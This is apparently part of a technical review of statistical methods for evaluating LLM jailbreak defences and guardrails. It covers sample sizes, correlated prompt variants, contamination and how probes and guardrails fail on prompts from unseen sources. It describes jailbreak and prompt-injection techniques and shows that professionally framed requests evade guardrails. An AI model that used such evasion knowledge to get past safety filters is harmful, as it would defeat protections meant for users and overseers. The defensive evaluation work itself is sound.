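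*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that anyone comparing models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. Few readers can work these out from the two models' overall percentages. Publishing the verdict on every prompt would serve the same purpose and let others run their own statistical tests.

### o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

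Beyer and colleagues examined whether the prompt sets behind a prominent claim were large enough to support it. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reasoning models such as o1 made a "Pareto improvement" on existing models, giving fewer harmful answers while also refusing fewer harmless prompts. The public evidence was a chart of results on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts behind the chart by measuring it in pixels, then compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet using an unpaired statistical test on each set.

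| Prompts and scoring | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human scoring | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

A Pareto improvement needs both differences to be real, and the XSTest difference could easily be chance. The StrongREJECT difference had a very small p-value, but Beyer and colleagues found that it shrank to two points, about six answers, under the human scores that Guan and colleagues had put in an appendix. People judged both models safer than the automated judge had, by 11.1 points for Claude but only 4.5 for o1. The small p-value came from an error in the automated judge, so a larger prompt set would only have lowered the p-value further.

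Beyer and colleagues still consider the original claim well supported, but the support comes from OpenAI's larger internal prompt sets, which outsiders cannot use.

Their tests also ignore the pairing, because a chart doesn't show which prompts each model failed on. On XSTest, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 if at least 13 of o1's 18 were also among Claude's 28, but not if fewer were, so the public data can't show whether the difference is significant. The human-scored gap on StrongREJECT would be significant only if o1 had failed on no prompt that Claude handled correctly.

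Without pairing, a test needs about 820 harmless prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one on XSTest. The harmless part of CoCoNot has 1,306 prompts. Beyer and colleagues point out that samples of this size are practical for measuring over-refusal, since each harmless prompt needs only one answer and no attack.

### What 20 prompts can show

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 attack prompts on each of seven open models, but used only 20 to test defences, on two of those models. The 20 were the first ten role-play prompts and the first ten with disguised text, such as encoded requests. The table gives the number of successful jailbreaks out of 20.

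| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| Filter for suspicious keywords | 7 | 5 |
| System prompt with a safety reminder | 2 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt first | 12 | 1 |
| Filter for unusual text | 10 | 9 |

Some of these differences are large enough to detect with 20 prompts. The reminder cut the jailbreaks on Mistral from ten to two. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.04 for this drop, regardless of how many of the same prompts succeeded both with and without the reminder, and the same is true of the reminder's effect on Llama. The keyword filter's effect is not significant on either model, even with the most favourable overlap.

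Paraphrasing appears to help on Llama and do harm on Mistral. The improvement on Llama is significant, but the harm on Mistral amounts to two extra jailbreaks, so its p-value cannot be lower than 0.5. Niloy and Rahaman say this difference is too small for a strong claim. They call all the defence results provisional because the judge, which searched for refusal phrases, had known defects, such as missing refusals written with curly apostrophes.

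False alarms are measured even less reliably. Niloy and Rahaman tested the two filters and the paraphraser on ten harmless prompts and report a false positive rate of 0%. With no false positives in ten prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 26%. A filter that blocks one in ten harmless prompts would have about a 35% chance of blocking none in a sample of ten.

### When many prompts carry little information

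All the calculations so far treat prompts as independent, but evaluators often turn each request into several prompts by translating it, rephrasing it or running it through different attacks. If a model readily helps with tax fraud, it will probably do so for several versions of the request, so a fifth version adds less information than a new request would.

Let m be the number of variants of each request and r the correlation between the verdicts on two variants of the same request. If r is 0, a failure on one variant doesn't make a failure on another any more likely. If r is 1, all the variants of a request succeed or fail together. The variance of the average of m such verdicts is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. A set of n prompts therefore gives the same precision as a smaller number of independent ones, its effective sample size:

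n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of this kind to evaluate its defence. Each of 1,120 requests appeared unaltered and with each of 22 attacks, giving 23 conditions and 25,760 prompts. If r is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 22 × 0.3 = 7.6, and the effective sample size is about 3,400. At a failure rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about ±1 percentage point, compared with ±0.4 for 25,760 independent prompts.

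More attacks would hardly increase the effective sample size, because as m grows it approaches the number of requests divided by r, here 1,120 ÷ 0.3, or about 3,700. Reš and colleagues also ran the prompts on 33 models and collected almost 850,000 scored answers with the defence and as many without it, but these all came from the same 1,120 requests. The effective sample size of 3,400 applies to claims about new requests under the same 22 attacks, while for claims about attacks that nobody has tried yet, it is closer to 22.

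Once evaluators have results, they can compute the standard error without guessing r. If every request has the same number of variants, the simplest method is to average the verdicts for each request and compute the standard error from those averages, treating each as a single observation. Another method is to resample whole requests at random, with all their variants, and measure how much the overall rate changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this second method on paraphrased questions. *evalci* (2026) introduces a software library that does such calculations, including paired comparisons, and also treats repeated answers to one prompt as a cluster.

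Failing to account for related questions can produce false findings. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper, reports that accounting for them can more than triple the standard errors on popular benchmarks. A gap that looks like three standard errors may then be only one.

### A set with a single request

The extreme case is a set in which every prompt makes the same request. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found one in the public data for MTK, which detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. The evaluation included 500 prompts from SAA, an attack family that puts a request into a fixed template and adds an optimised suffix. All 500 shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix. With r = 0.3, the formula gives an effective sample size of 500 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.3), or about three.

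Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt the set with 850 different requests (520 from AdvBench and 330 from another collection) and kept the template and suffixes. They call the result SAA-850. The table shows the share of prompts that MTK detected on four models when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
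| Released set, one request | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| SAA-850 | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| SAA-850 without the suffixes | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

The result from the released set was almost exactly right. MTK was apparently reacting to the template and suffix, so what the prompt asked for made little difference. But the released set alone could not have shown this, and a defence that responds to the request itself might have behaved quite differently on the other 849 prompts.

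The new requests did not make the prompts independent either, since they still shared a template and a method of attack. On Llama 2, lowering the threshold slightly raised MTK's detection rate on the released prompts from 11.4% to 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Nearly all 500 prompts had scores in the same narrow band and crossed the threshold together. An interval calculated as if the 500 prompts were independent would put the detection rate between about 9% and 15%, and would not reflect that a small change of threshold could take it to 100%.

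### Spending a fixed number of answers

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 answers. They could come from 1,000 requests with one answer each, or from 100 requests with ten. Let R be the number of requests and K the number of answers to each. The variance of the measured ASR is

V ÷ R + W ÷ (R × K).

V is the variance in the chance of success across requests, and W is the average variance between answers to the same request. They add up to p(1 − p). The ratio V ÷ (V + W) is the correlation r between two answers to the same request, so the effective sample size formula applies again, with K in place of m.

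Take an ASR of 10% and r = 0.3. Then V + W = 0.09, V = 0.027 and W = 0.063.

- 1,000 requests answered once: 0.027 ÷ 1,000 + 0.063 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00009, a standard error of 0.9 points.
- 100 requests answered ten times: 0.027 ÷ 100 + 0.063 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00033, a standard error of 1.8 points.

The second design is only as precise as 270 requests answered once. New requests reduce both terms of the formula, while repeated answers reduce only the second. If each answer uses the same share of the budget, using more requests is therefore never worse for estimating an average ASR.

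Repeating requests still helps when no more are available. With 100 requests, going from one answer each to ten reduces the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.8, but further repeats can't reduce it below 1.6. Miller recommends resampling to reduce variance, but advises against changing the model's temperature to do so, because that would change the behaviour being tested.

The calculation also changes when each request needs an expensive attack. If preparing the attack on a request costs C and each answer costs c, the most efficient number of answers per request is

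K = √((C ÷ c) × (1 − r) ÷ r).

Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, an attack that searches for a suffix, needs 256,000 runs of the model per prompt at its default settings. Generating a 500-token answer needs about 500 runs. On this rough comparison, C ÷ c is about 500, and with r = 0.3 the best K is around 34. Finding the suffix takes far more compute than generating an answer, so the evaluator may as well sample many answers to it.

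All this assumes that repeated answers to the same prompt vary. Many jailbreak studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so repeated answers should be identical and r should be 1. Beyer and colleagues object that chatbots don't normally use greedy decoding, and that a model that refuses under it may still give harmful answers fairly often under the settings its users get.

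### Rare and random failures

Testing a claim about an individual request requires repeated answers to that request. If a model gives harmful help with a request 2% of the time, three answers have a 6% chance of including a harmful one, and 100 answers have an 87% chance. To show that the failure rate on a request is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 safe answers in a row.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. On the three-answer test, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts, and failures appeared in many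 more risk categories. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did so 1.3% of the time.

Part of this was inevitable, because the share of prompts without a failure can only fall as answers are added, while the expected average failure rate stays the same. The two tests also used different scoring rules, and the second counted gibberish as a failure. The estimated failure rates stabilised after 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Beyond that, a budget is better used on new prompts than on more answers to the same ones. The deep test collected 9,000 answers per model but covered only 90 prompts. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers from a hosted model may not be independent, because they share the same servers and software. If so, intervals that assume independence are too narrow.

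An evaluator can save answers by deciding where to sample next as the results arrive. In the method of Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, each prompt has an unknown probability of refusal, and the aim is to count the prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 80%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each prompt's refusal probability a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to represent what is known about it.
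2. Work out, for every prompt, how much one more answer would be expected to reduce the uncertainty in the count.
3. Sample an answer to the prompt with the largest expected reduction, update its distribution, and return to step 2.

Suppose the model has refused one prompt ten times out of ten and another four times out of five. If all refusal probabilities are assumed equally likely at first, the first prompt's refusal probability has a 91% chance of exceeding the 80% threshold, and the second's has a 34% chance. Another answer to the first prompt would probably change little, so the method samples the second.

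On two benchmarks of AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than going through the prompts in turn. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini and a threshold of 95%, it saved nothing, because the model refused most of the requests nearly every time and confirming that a refusal rate exceeds 95% takes many answers per request. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54% to 84%, because a few answers were enough for the clear cases.

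The same distributions can be used to estimate the refusal rate for the worst prompt in the set, which an average hides. Kher and colleagues found a 90% probability that GPT-4o mini refused at least one of the 100 requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker who wanted an answer to that request wouldn't need a jailbreak. The distributions cover only these 100 requests, so they don't show how often the model would refuse similar ones.

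Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who recomputes a Clopper–Pearson interval after every batch and stops when it looks good will overstate the defence's safety. Kher and colleagues' distributions, by contrast, remain valid when the evaluator uses earlier results to choose the next prompt. In that case, the average ASR must weight every prompt equally, since pooling all the answers would give more weight to the prompts sampled most.

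### The case for small sets

Researchers still use small prompt sets largely because strong attacks take a lot of compute. Besides GCG, Beyer and colleagues cite PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another. They estimate that PAIR, one of the less compute-intensive attacks, takes up to 60,000 model runs per prompt, before any judging. Requiring every paper to use thousands of prompts would shut out many university groups and slow down everyone else's experiments.

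A small set can also be enough, depending on the claim being tested. Beyer and colleagues point to a study that needed only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model reach very high success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 93% to 100%, which is more than enough to refute a claim that the defence is robust. Supporting such a claim takes far more requests, because a defence that withstands all 50 attacks could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

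Careful selection can make a small set of prompts more informative than a random set of the same size. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Polo and colleagues in which 100 chosen questions closely reproduced models' scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark with over 15,000 questions. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to defences, because MMLU measures knowledge and a new defence may fail on different prompts from those that separated earlier models. A chosen subset also can't be a better guide than the full set to prompts outside it.

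Beyer and colleagues object mainly to subsets that each team picks for itself. These save the team computing time but use more of other people's, because anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the earlier defences on the new subset. They propose that every new benchmark come with a small, fixed development split alongside the full set. Researchers would use the split for quick experiments and for comparing versions of a method, and the full set for the claims in the abstract. They admit that reviewers might come to accept results on the split as sufficient, and that nobody would then run the full set. They want each benchmark's documentation to state what a result on the split can support, and reviewers to insist on the full set for the main claims.

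## Testing on prompts from sources the defence has not seen

More prompts make a result more precise, but only for the source the prompts came from. Testing a guardrail on 10,000 prompts from one public dataset will give a narrow confidence interval, but the guardrail may still do much worse on prompts from another source.

One possible cause is contamination, which means that the developers trained the defence on the test prompts or on near copies of them. This can happen by accident, because people copy public benchmarks into larger collections, and a developer who trains on several of these collections may not notice that they contain a benchmark.

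A defence can also learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm. For example, a classifier trained on AdvBench's harmful requests, which are short commands, and on harmless emails from the energy company Enron could separate the two by format alone. A classifier that did this would get a perfect score on new prompts from the same two sources, but might flag a harmless command and pass a harmful email. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Shortcuts are easiest to learn when each dataset is all harmful or all harmless, because any feature that identifies the dataset then also predicts the label.

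Removing the test prompts from the training data prevents contamination, but the defence can still learn shortcuts from other prompts in the same dataset. To detect those shortcuts, an evaluator has to keep the whole dataset out of training.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested defences on prompts from unseen sources, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or other text that a model processes for its user. Fomin merged two datasets because they were so similar, leaving 17, of which six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless, and six are mixed.

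The defence under test was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. For each prompt, Fomin ran Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the 4,096 numbers in its last layer at the end of the user's message. Logistic regression then learned a weight for each number and turned the weighted sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious.

The leave-one-dataset-out test works like this:

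1. Set one dataset aside and train the probe on the other 16.
2. Score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
3. Repeat for each dataset, so that every prompt gets a score from a probe that has never seen its source.
4. Report the accuracy on each dataset, and pool all the scores to calculate one AUC.

Ordinary cross-validation differs only in how it divides the data. It shuffles the prompts from all the datasets together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The training and test data share no prompts, but both contain prompts from every dataset.

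| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets left out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUCs printed for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points.) The four probes look nearly identical under cross-validation, so it would not have revealed that the Qwen probes transfer much worse than the others. The official test splits for six of the datasets were no better at revealing poor transfer, with an AUC of 0.997 on Llama.

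Some of the fall may come from the pooling. The 17 probes' scores aren't all on the same scale, and the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This is still a weakness in the probes, since an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing where the next prompt will come from.

At a threshold of 0.5, results vary far more between individual datasets than a reader would expect from the pooled figure. In this table, accuracy is the detection rate for the all-malicious datasets and 100% minus the false positive rate for the harmless ones.

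| Dataset left out (probe on Llama 3.1 8B) | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections hidden in the output of a software tool | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 99.6% |
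| Enron | Harmless emails | 82.6% |

The probe caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests without a jailbreak. AdvBench was still in the training data when HarmBench was left out, which raised the HarmBench figure. When Fomin removed both at once, accuracy across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

The InjecAgent result for Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent but is hard to interpret. The same test on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of InjecAgent's prompts, and a probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B detected 28.7%. None of the harmless datasets seems to contain conversations in which a model uses tools, so the probe on Llama 3.1 8B may flag any conversation in that unfamiliar format, harmful or not. Running the probe on harmless conversations that involve tool use would test this.

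Accuracy varies so much between datasets that even 105,000 prompts don't give a very precise estimate for a new one. Fomin reports a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC, calculated as if every prompt were independent. If each dataset instead counts as one observation, the average accuracy of 80.6% has a standard error of 4 points, and the standard deviation between datasets is 16 points. On a new source, the probe might therefore classify anywhere from about half to nearly all of the prompts correctly.

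*False Sense of Security* (2025) provides independent evidence that probes behave this way. It reports accuracies above 98% on familiar data for every combination of model and dataset, and falls of 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. Some accuracies were close to zero, which is far worse than guessing, so those probes had probably learned a cue that indicated the wrong answer on the new data.

### Whether shortcuts explain the gap

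A probe can only use a dataset's identity if the activations reveal it. To check, Fomin trained a second classifier to say which of the 18 original datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations that the main probe used, and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, against 5.6% for random guessing. (A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, here 131,072, of which only a few dozen are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as role play.)

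This shows that shortcuts were available, but not that the probe took them. The retention metric looks for features whose importance depends on a single dataset. Let w be a feature's weight in a probe trained on everything, and wᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r = the smallest value of wᵢ ÷ w over all the datasets.

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, at least 1.8 when most of the datasets are left out one at a time, and 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out, its r is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut when its r is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The proportion depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

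Retention can also be low because the dataset left out was the only one with a particular kind of attack. Six of the 14 features on Llama lost their weight when Mosscap was left out, and Mosscap is the only password-extraction dataset after the merger. Even a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract passwords would lose its weight, because it would not help the probe classify the remaining data. Part of the gap between the two tests is therefore probably due to kinds of attack missing from the training data rather than to shortcuts.

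Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the results. The average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features took over, and Fomin accordingly doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Nor is the gap confined to datasets with a single label. On five of the six mixed datasets, it averaged 12.5 points of accuracy. (The sixth is 95% malicious.)

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources:

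- Training the probe against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset improved results on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets were unstable.
- Giving small datasets more weight, by two different formulas, lowered results by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Balancing kinds of attack instead lowered them by 0.8.
- Balancing harmful and harmless prompts changed nothing.
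- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points, the best result of the seven.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset lowered results by 1.75 points.

Removing the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions lowered performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about harm. It may not be possible to cleanly separate a prompt's source from its content, at least with a linear method.

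Fomin notes several limits of the test. It measures how well a classifier copes with a different fixed collection of prompts, rather than with an attacker who adapts to it. The result also depends on which datasets are chosen. If several were built in the same way, leaving one out is too easy a test, and if none resembles real traffic, the result could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The test requires one round of training per dataset, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could be prohibitive for a large guardrail. Only someone who can retrain the defence can run it.

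### Small classifiers and large guardrails

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared 15 defences, most of which they could not retrain. They trained four classifiers themselves: a random forest based only on which words a prompt contains, and fine-tuned versions of three small language models, BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The other 11 included commercial moderation services, a filter for unusual text, and guardrails built on large language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian.

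One evaluation used 27 datasets, divided into two groups. In the first group, 80% of each of the 18 datasets was used for training and validation and 20% for testing. The other nine datasets were kept out of training. After duplicates were removed, the first group had 11,387 test prompts, 1,844 of them harmful, and the second had 10,703, 376 of them harmful.

| Defence | Trained for the study | Detection rate, first group | Detection rate, second group |
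|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | Yes | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | Yes | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | No | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | No | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | No | 21.7% | 55.1% |

Only the first four rows compare familiar sources with unfamiliar ones. The developers of the other defences chose their own training data, which could include datasets from either group. For those defences, the columns just show results on two different mixtures of prompts, which is how ProtectAI's detection rate can more than double on the group meant to be harder. The results for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety are unusable because they are identical in the tables for the two groups, and a defence that misses 41.5% of harmful prompts could not reach the printed accuracy of 98.3% on the first group.

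DeBERTa came close to Granite Guardian on the second group, raised fewer false alarms and took about a fiftieth of the time to process each prompt. Zizzo and colleagues conclude from results like this that either public datasets cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case small classifiers can detect them with far less computation, or large guardrails generalise better and the public datasets are too narrow to show it.

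The second possibility looks more likely, because the unseen datasets are not very different from the training data. The paper describes one of them, MaliciousInstruct, as similar to AdvBench, and most of AdvBench was in training. Two others contain role-play jailbreaks collected from the web, and the training data included most of a set of 652 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and similar places. There are also only 376 harmful prompts, so the gap between DeBERTa and Granite Guardian is about 13 prompts, too few to say which is better.

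The first group has its own leak between training and test data. Three of its datasets use the same requests from AdvBench, one in plain form, one with suffixes from the GCG attack, and one rewritten by AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts. Removing duplicates doesn't catch these because the texts differ, and Zizzo and colleagues describe no step to keep all three versions of a request on the same side of the split. If each dataset was split independently, a request in the test data had a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of appearing in the training data in at least one other version.

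### Public prompts and newly written ones

An evaluator who can't retrain a defence can instead write prompts that its developers cannot have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that accuracy fell for every guardrail and suggests contamination as a possible reason.

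Accuracy is a poor way to compare a guardrail's performance on the public and new prompts, because the new set has a much smaller share of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even if it had learned nothing from either set.

The published totals give the detection rates on new and public prompts to within a few percentage points. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 49 of the 145 new prompts, of which 135 were harmful and 10 harmless. It therefore flagged between 39 and 49 of the harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. It flagged about 767 harmful prompts in total, so it flagged 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90% to 91%. (Young's counts by source add up to 100 prompts too many, but the stated totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless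 prompts reproduce the published accuracies.) The results of this calculation differ widely between guardrails.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
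| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its 26-point fall in accuracy almost entirely disappears when only harmful prompts are counted. Qwen3Guard's fall remains and is, if anything, slightly larger than its fall in accuracy. The results therefore support the claim that the best performer on public prompts got much worse on new ones, but not the claim that every guardrail did.

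Contamination may not have caused that fall, because the new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. Public prompts tend to name the harm outright, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the new ones put the harmful aim in a professional setting. For example, somebody claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's supplier database. Out of context, a prompt like that could come from an honest supplier. Young wrote the prompts with an idea of what would get through, and acknowledges that the gap could reflect their style instead of memorised benchmarks.

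Separating the explanations would take two more sets of prompts: new requests written in the blunt public style, and the old public requests rewritten in the professional style. Suppose a guardrail detects 90% of the original public prompts. If it detects 88% of the new blunt requests and 35% of the rewritten ones, the change in style explains the drop. If it detects 50% of the new blunt requests, prior exposure to the public prompts must account for much of the drop, assuming the new requests are equally harmful and clear.

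In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector with others, including ProtectAI v2, on two prompt sets. ProtectAI had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a private set of 50 injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts generated by a language model, but an F1 of 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues took this as evidence of memorisation. They acknowledge that the private set may repeat public attack patterns.

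But ProtectAI's developers built it to detect prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts are plain requests with no injection or jailbreak in them. Fomin found the same pattern on much larger sets. ProtectAI flagged 0% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but 73.6% of jailbreaks and 100% of attempts to extract a password. ProtectAI would presumably miss plain requests whether or not it had memorised anything. The result is a good reason not to use ProtectAI alone as a filter for harmful requests, but it is almost no evidence about contamination.

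The F1 of 0.000 is also misleading, because a lower threshold would raise it. Neves and colleagues present it as the best that any threshold could achieve, but half the prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 on this set is only slightly better than that, and its false positive rate is 53%. The AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, are 0.747 for GuardNet and 0.600 for ProtectAI.

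### Building an unfamiliar test set

The first step is to remove duplicates across all sources, including the data used to set a guardrail's threshold. In the study of MTK described earlier, Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts that appeared in both their calibration and test data. This step is still needed when whole datasets are left out of training, because a prompt in an excluded dataset may have a copy in one that remains. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset.

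Jaccard similarity can be used to identify near copies of a prompt. It is the number of short fragments that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Two prompts with 20 fragments each, 18 of them shared, score 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82. *Gate AI* (2026) groups prompts whose Jaccard similarity is about 0.8 or more, and checks for leakage by running a second cross-validation that never divides a group between the training and test data.

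This measure misses a request hidden inside a jailbreak. If the plain request has ten fragments and the jailbreak contains those ten plus 90 others, the similarity is only 0.1. *Gate AI* therefore also groups prompts by the parent prompt they were made from. An evaluator who turns a request into several prompts should record the original request for each one, so that all the versions can be kept together. Translations and paraphrases from other people's datasets don't have this label, so the evaluator will have to search for them by meaning and check the closest matches by hand.

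The next step is to hold out whole datasets, along with any others that borrow from them. Someone who trains on AdvBench can't treat all of JailbreakBench as unseen, since the two overlap. If training once per dataset is impractical, a few fixed test sets are a reasonable substitute. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public datasets and tests on three fixed sets from other sources. One of these test sets pairs attacks with harmless prompts that use the same suspicious wording. The threshold has to come from the training sources, because choosing the best one separately for each test set would hide the shifts in score that Fomin found.

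An evaluator who can't retrain a defence can use the developer's list of training datasets to see which public sets to avoid. Without such a list, only prompts written after the defence was finished are certain to be new, and even those may closely resemble old ones.

The remaining protection is a private test set written by people who didn't build the defence. They shouldn't try drafts on the defence and keep the ones that work, because that would inflate the attack success rate (ASR). The set needs harmless prompts in the same style and proportion as the public set used for comparison, or accuracy on the two sets will differ for the reason given above for Llama Guard. A private set becomes less useful with repeated use, because each time a developer changes a defence in response to a private score, the defence becomes a little more fitted to that set, even if the developer never sees a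 prompt. Testing a hosted model also sends the prompts to the company that runs it.

The evaluator has to replace the prompts from time to time, which is expensive if people write them all. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automate most of the work. They start with 200 requests from HarmBench and run existing attacks against four small open models to produce a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then try these prompts on all four models and keep the 500 that break the most models. Anyone can run the same 500 prompts on other models without repeating the attacks.

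On ten models not used in the construction, the selected prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. In a wider test on 13 held-out models, including larger, newer and specialised ones, the ASR exceeded the development models' average on ten. Zhang and colleagues write that it was above 60% on every held-out model, but one of their tables lists 7.0% for LLAMA3-8B-RR, apparently the version of Llama 3 trained with Circuit Breakers.

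Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark without any of the first one's prompts and ranked the ten models again. The ranking changed little. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.82, which means that four of the 45 pairs of models changed places. Dropping one family of development models changed two or three pairs. An evaluator could therefore replace an old set of prompts and still roughly compare the new results with the old ones, except for models that were close together.

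Choosing the most successful prompts makes models hard to tell apart, because nearly every prompt then works on nearly every model. When Zhang and colleagues chose prompts this way, the 95% intervals of the two models did not overlap in 71% of pairs. When they instead picked the best prompts for each request in turn, the figure rose to 84%. The second method is better for comparing defences. It lowered the average ASR to 73.3%, but it covered all 200 requests, while the first method covered 77.5% of them.

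The 200 requests are public and stay the same at each renewal. A defence trained on HarmBench would still recognise the requests in the new prompts, so the evaluator should replace the requests as well. The prompts also come from attacks on undefended models. A defence like the one that scored 7.0% may be strong, or it may only be different enough from the four development models that their jailbreaks don't transfer. An evaluator would need an attack tuned against that defence to find out.

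## Covering different topics and wordings of harmful requests

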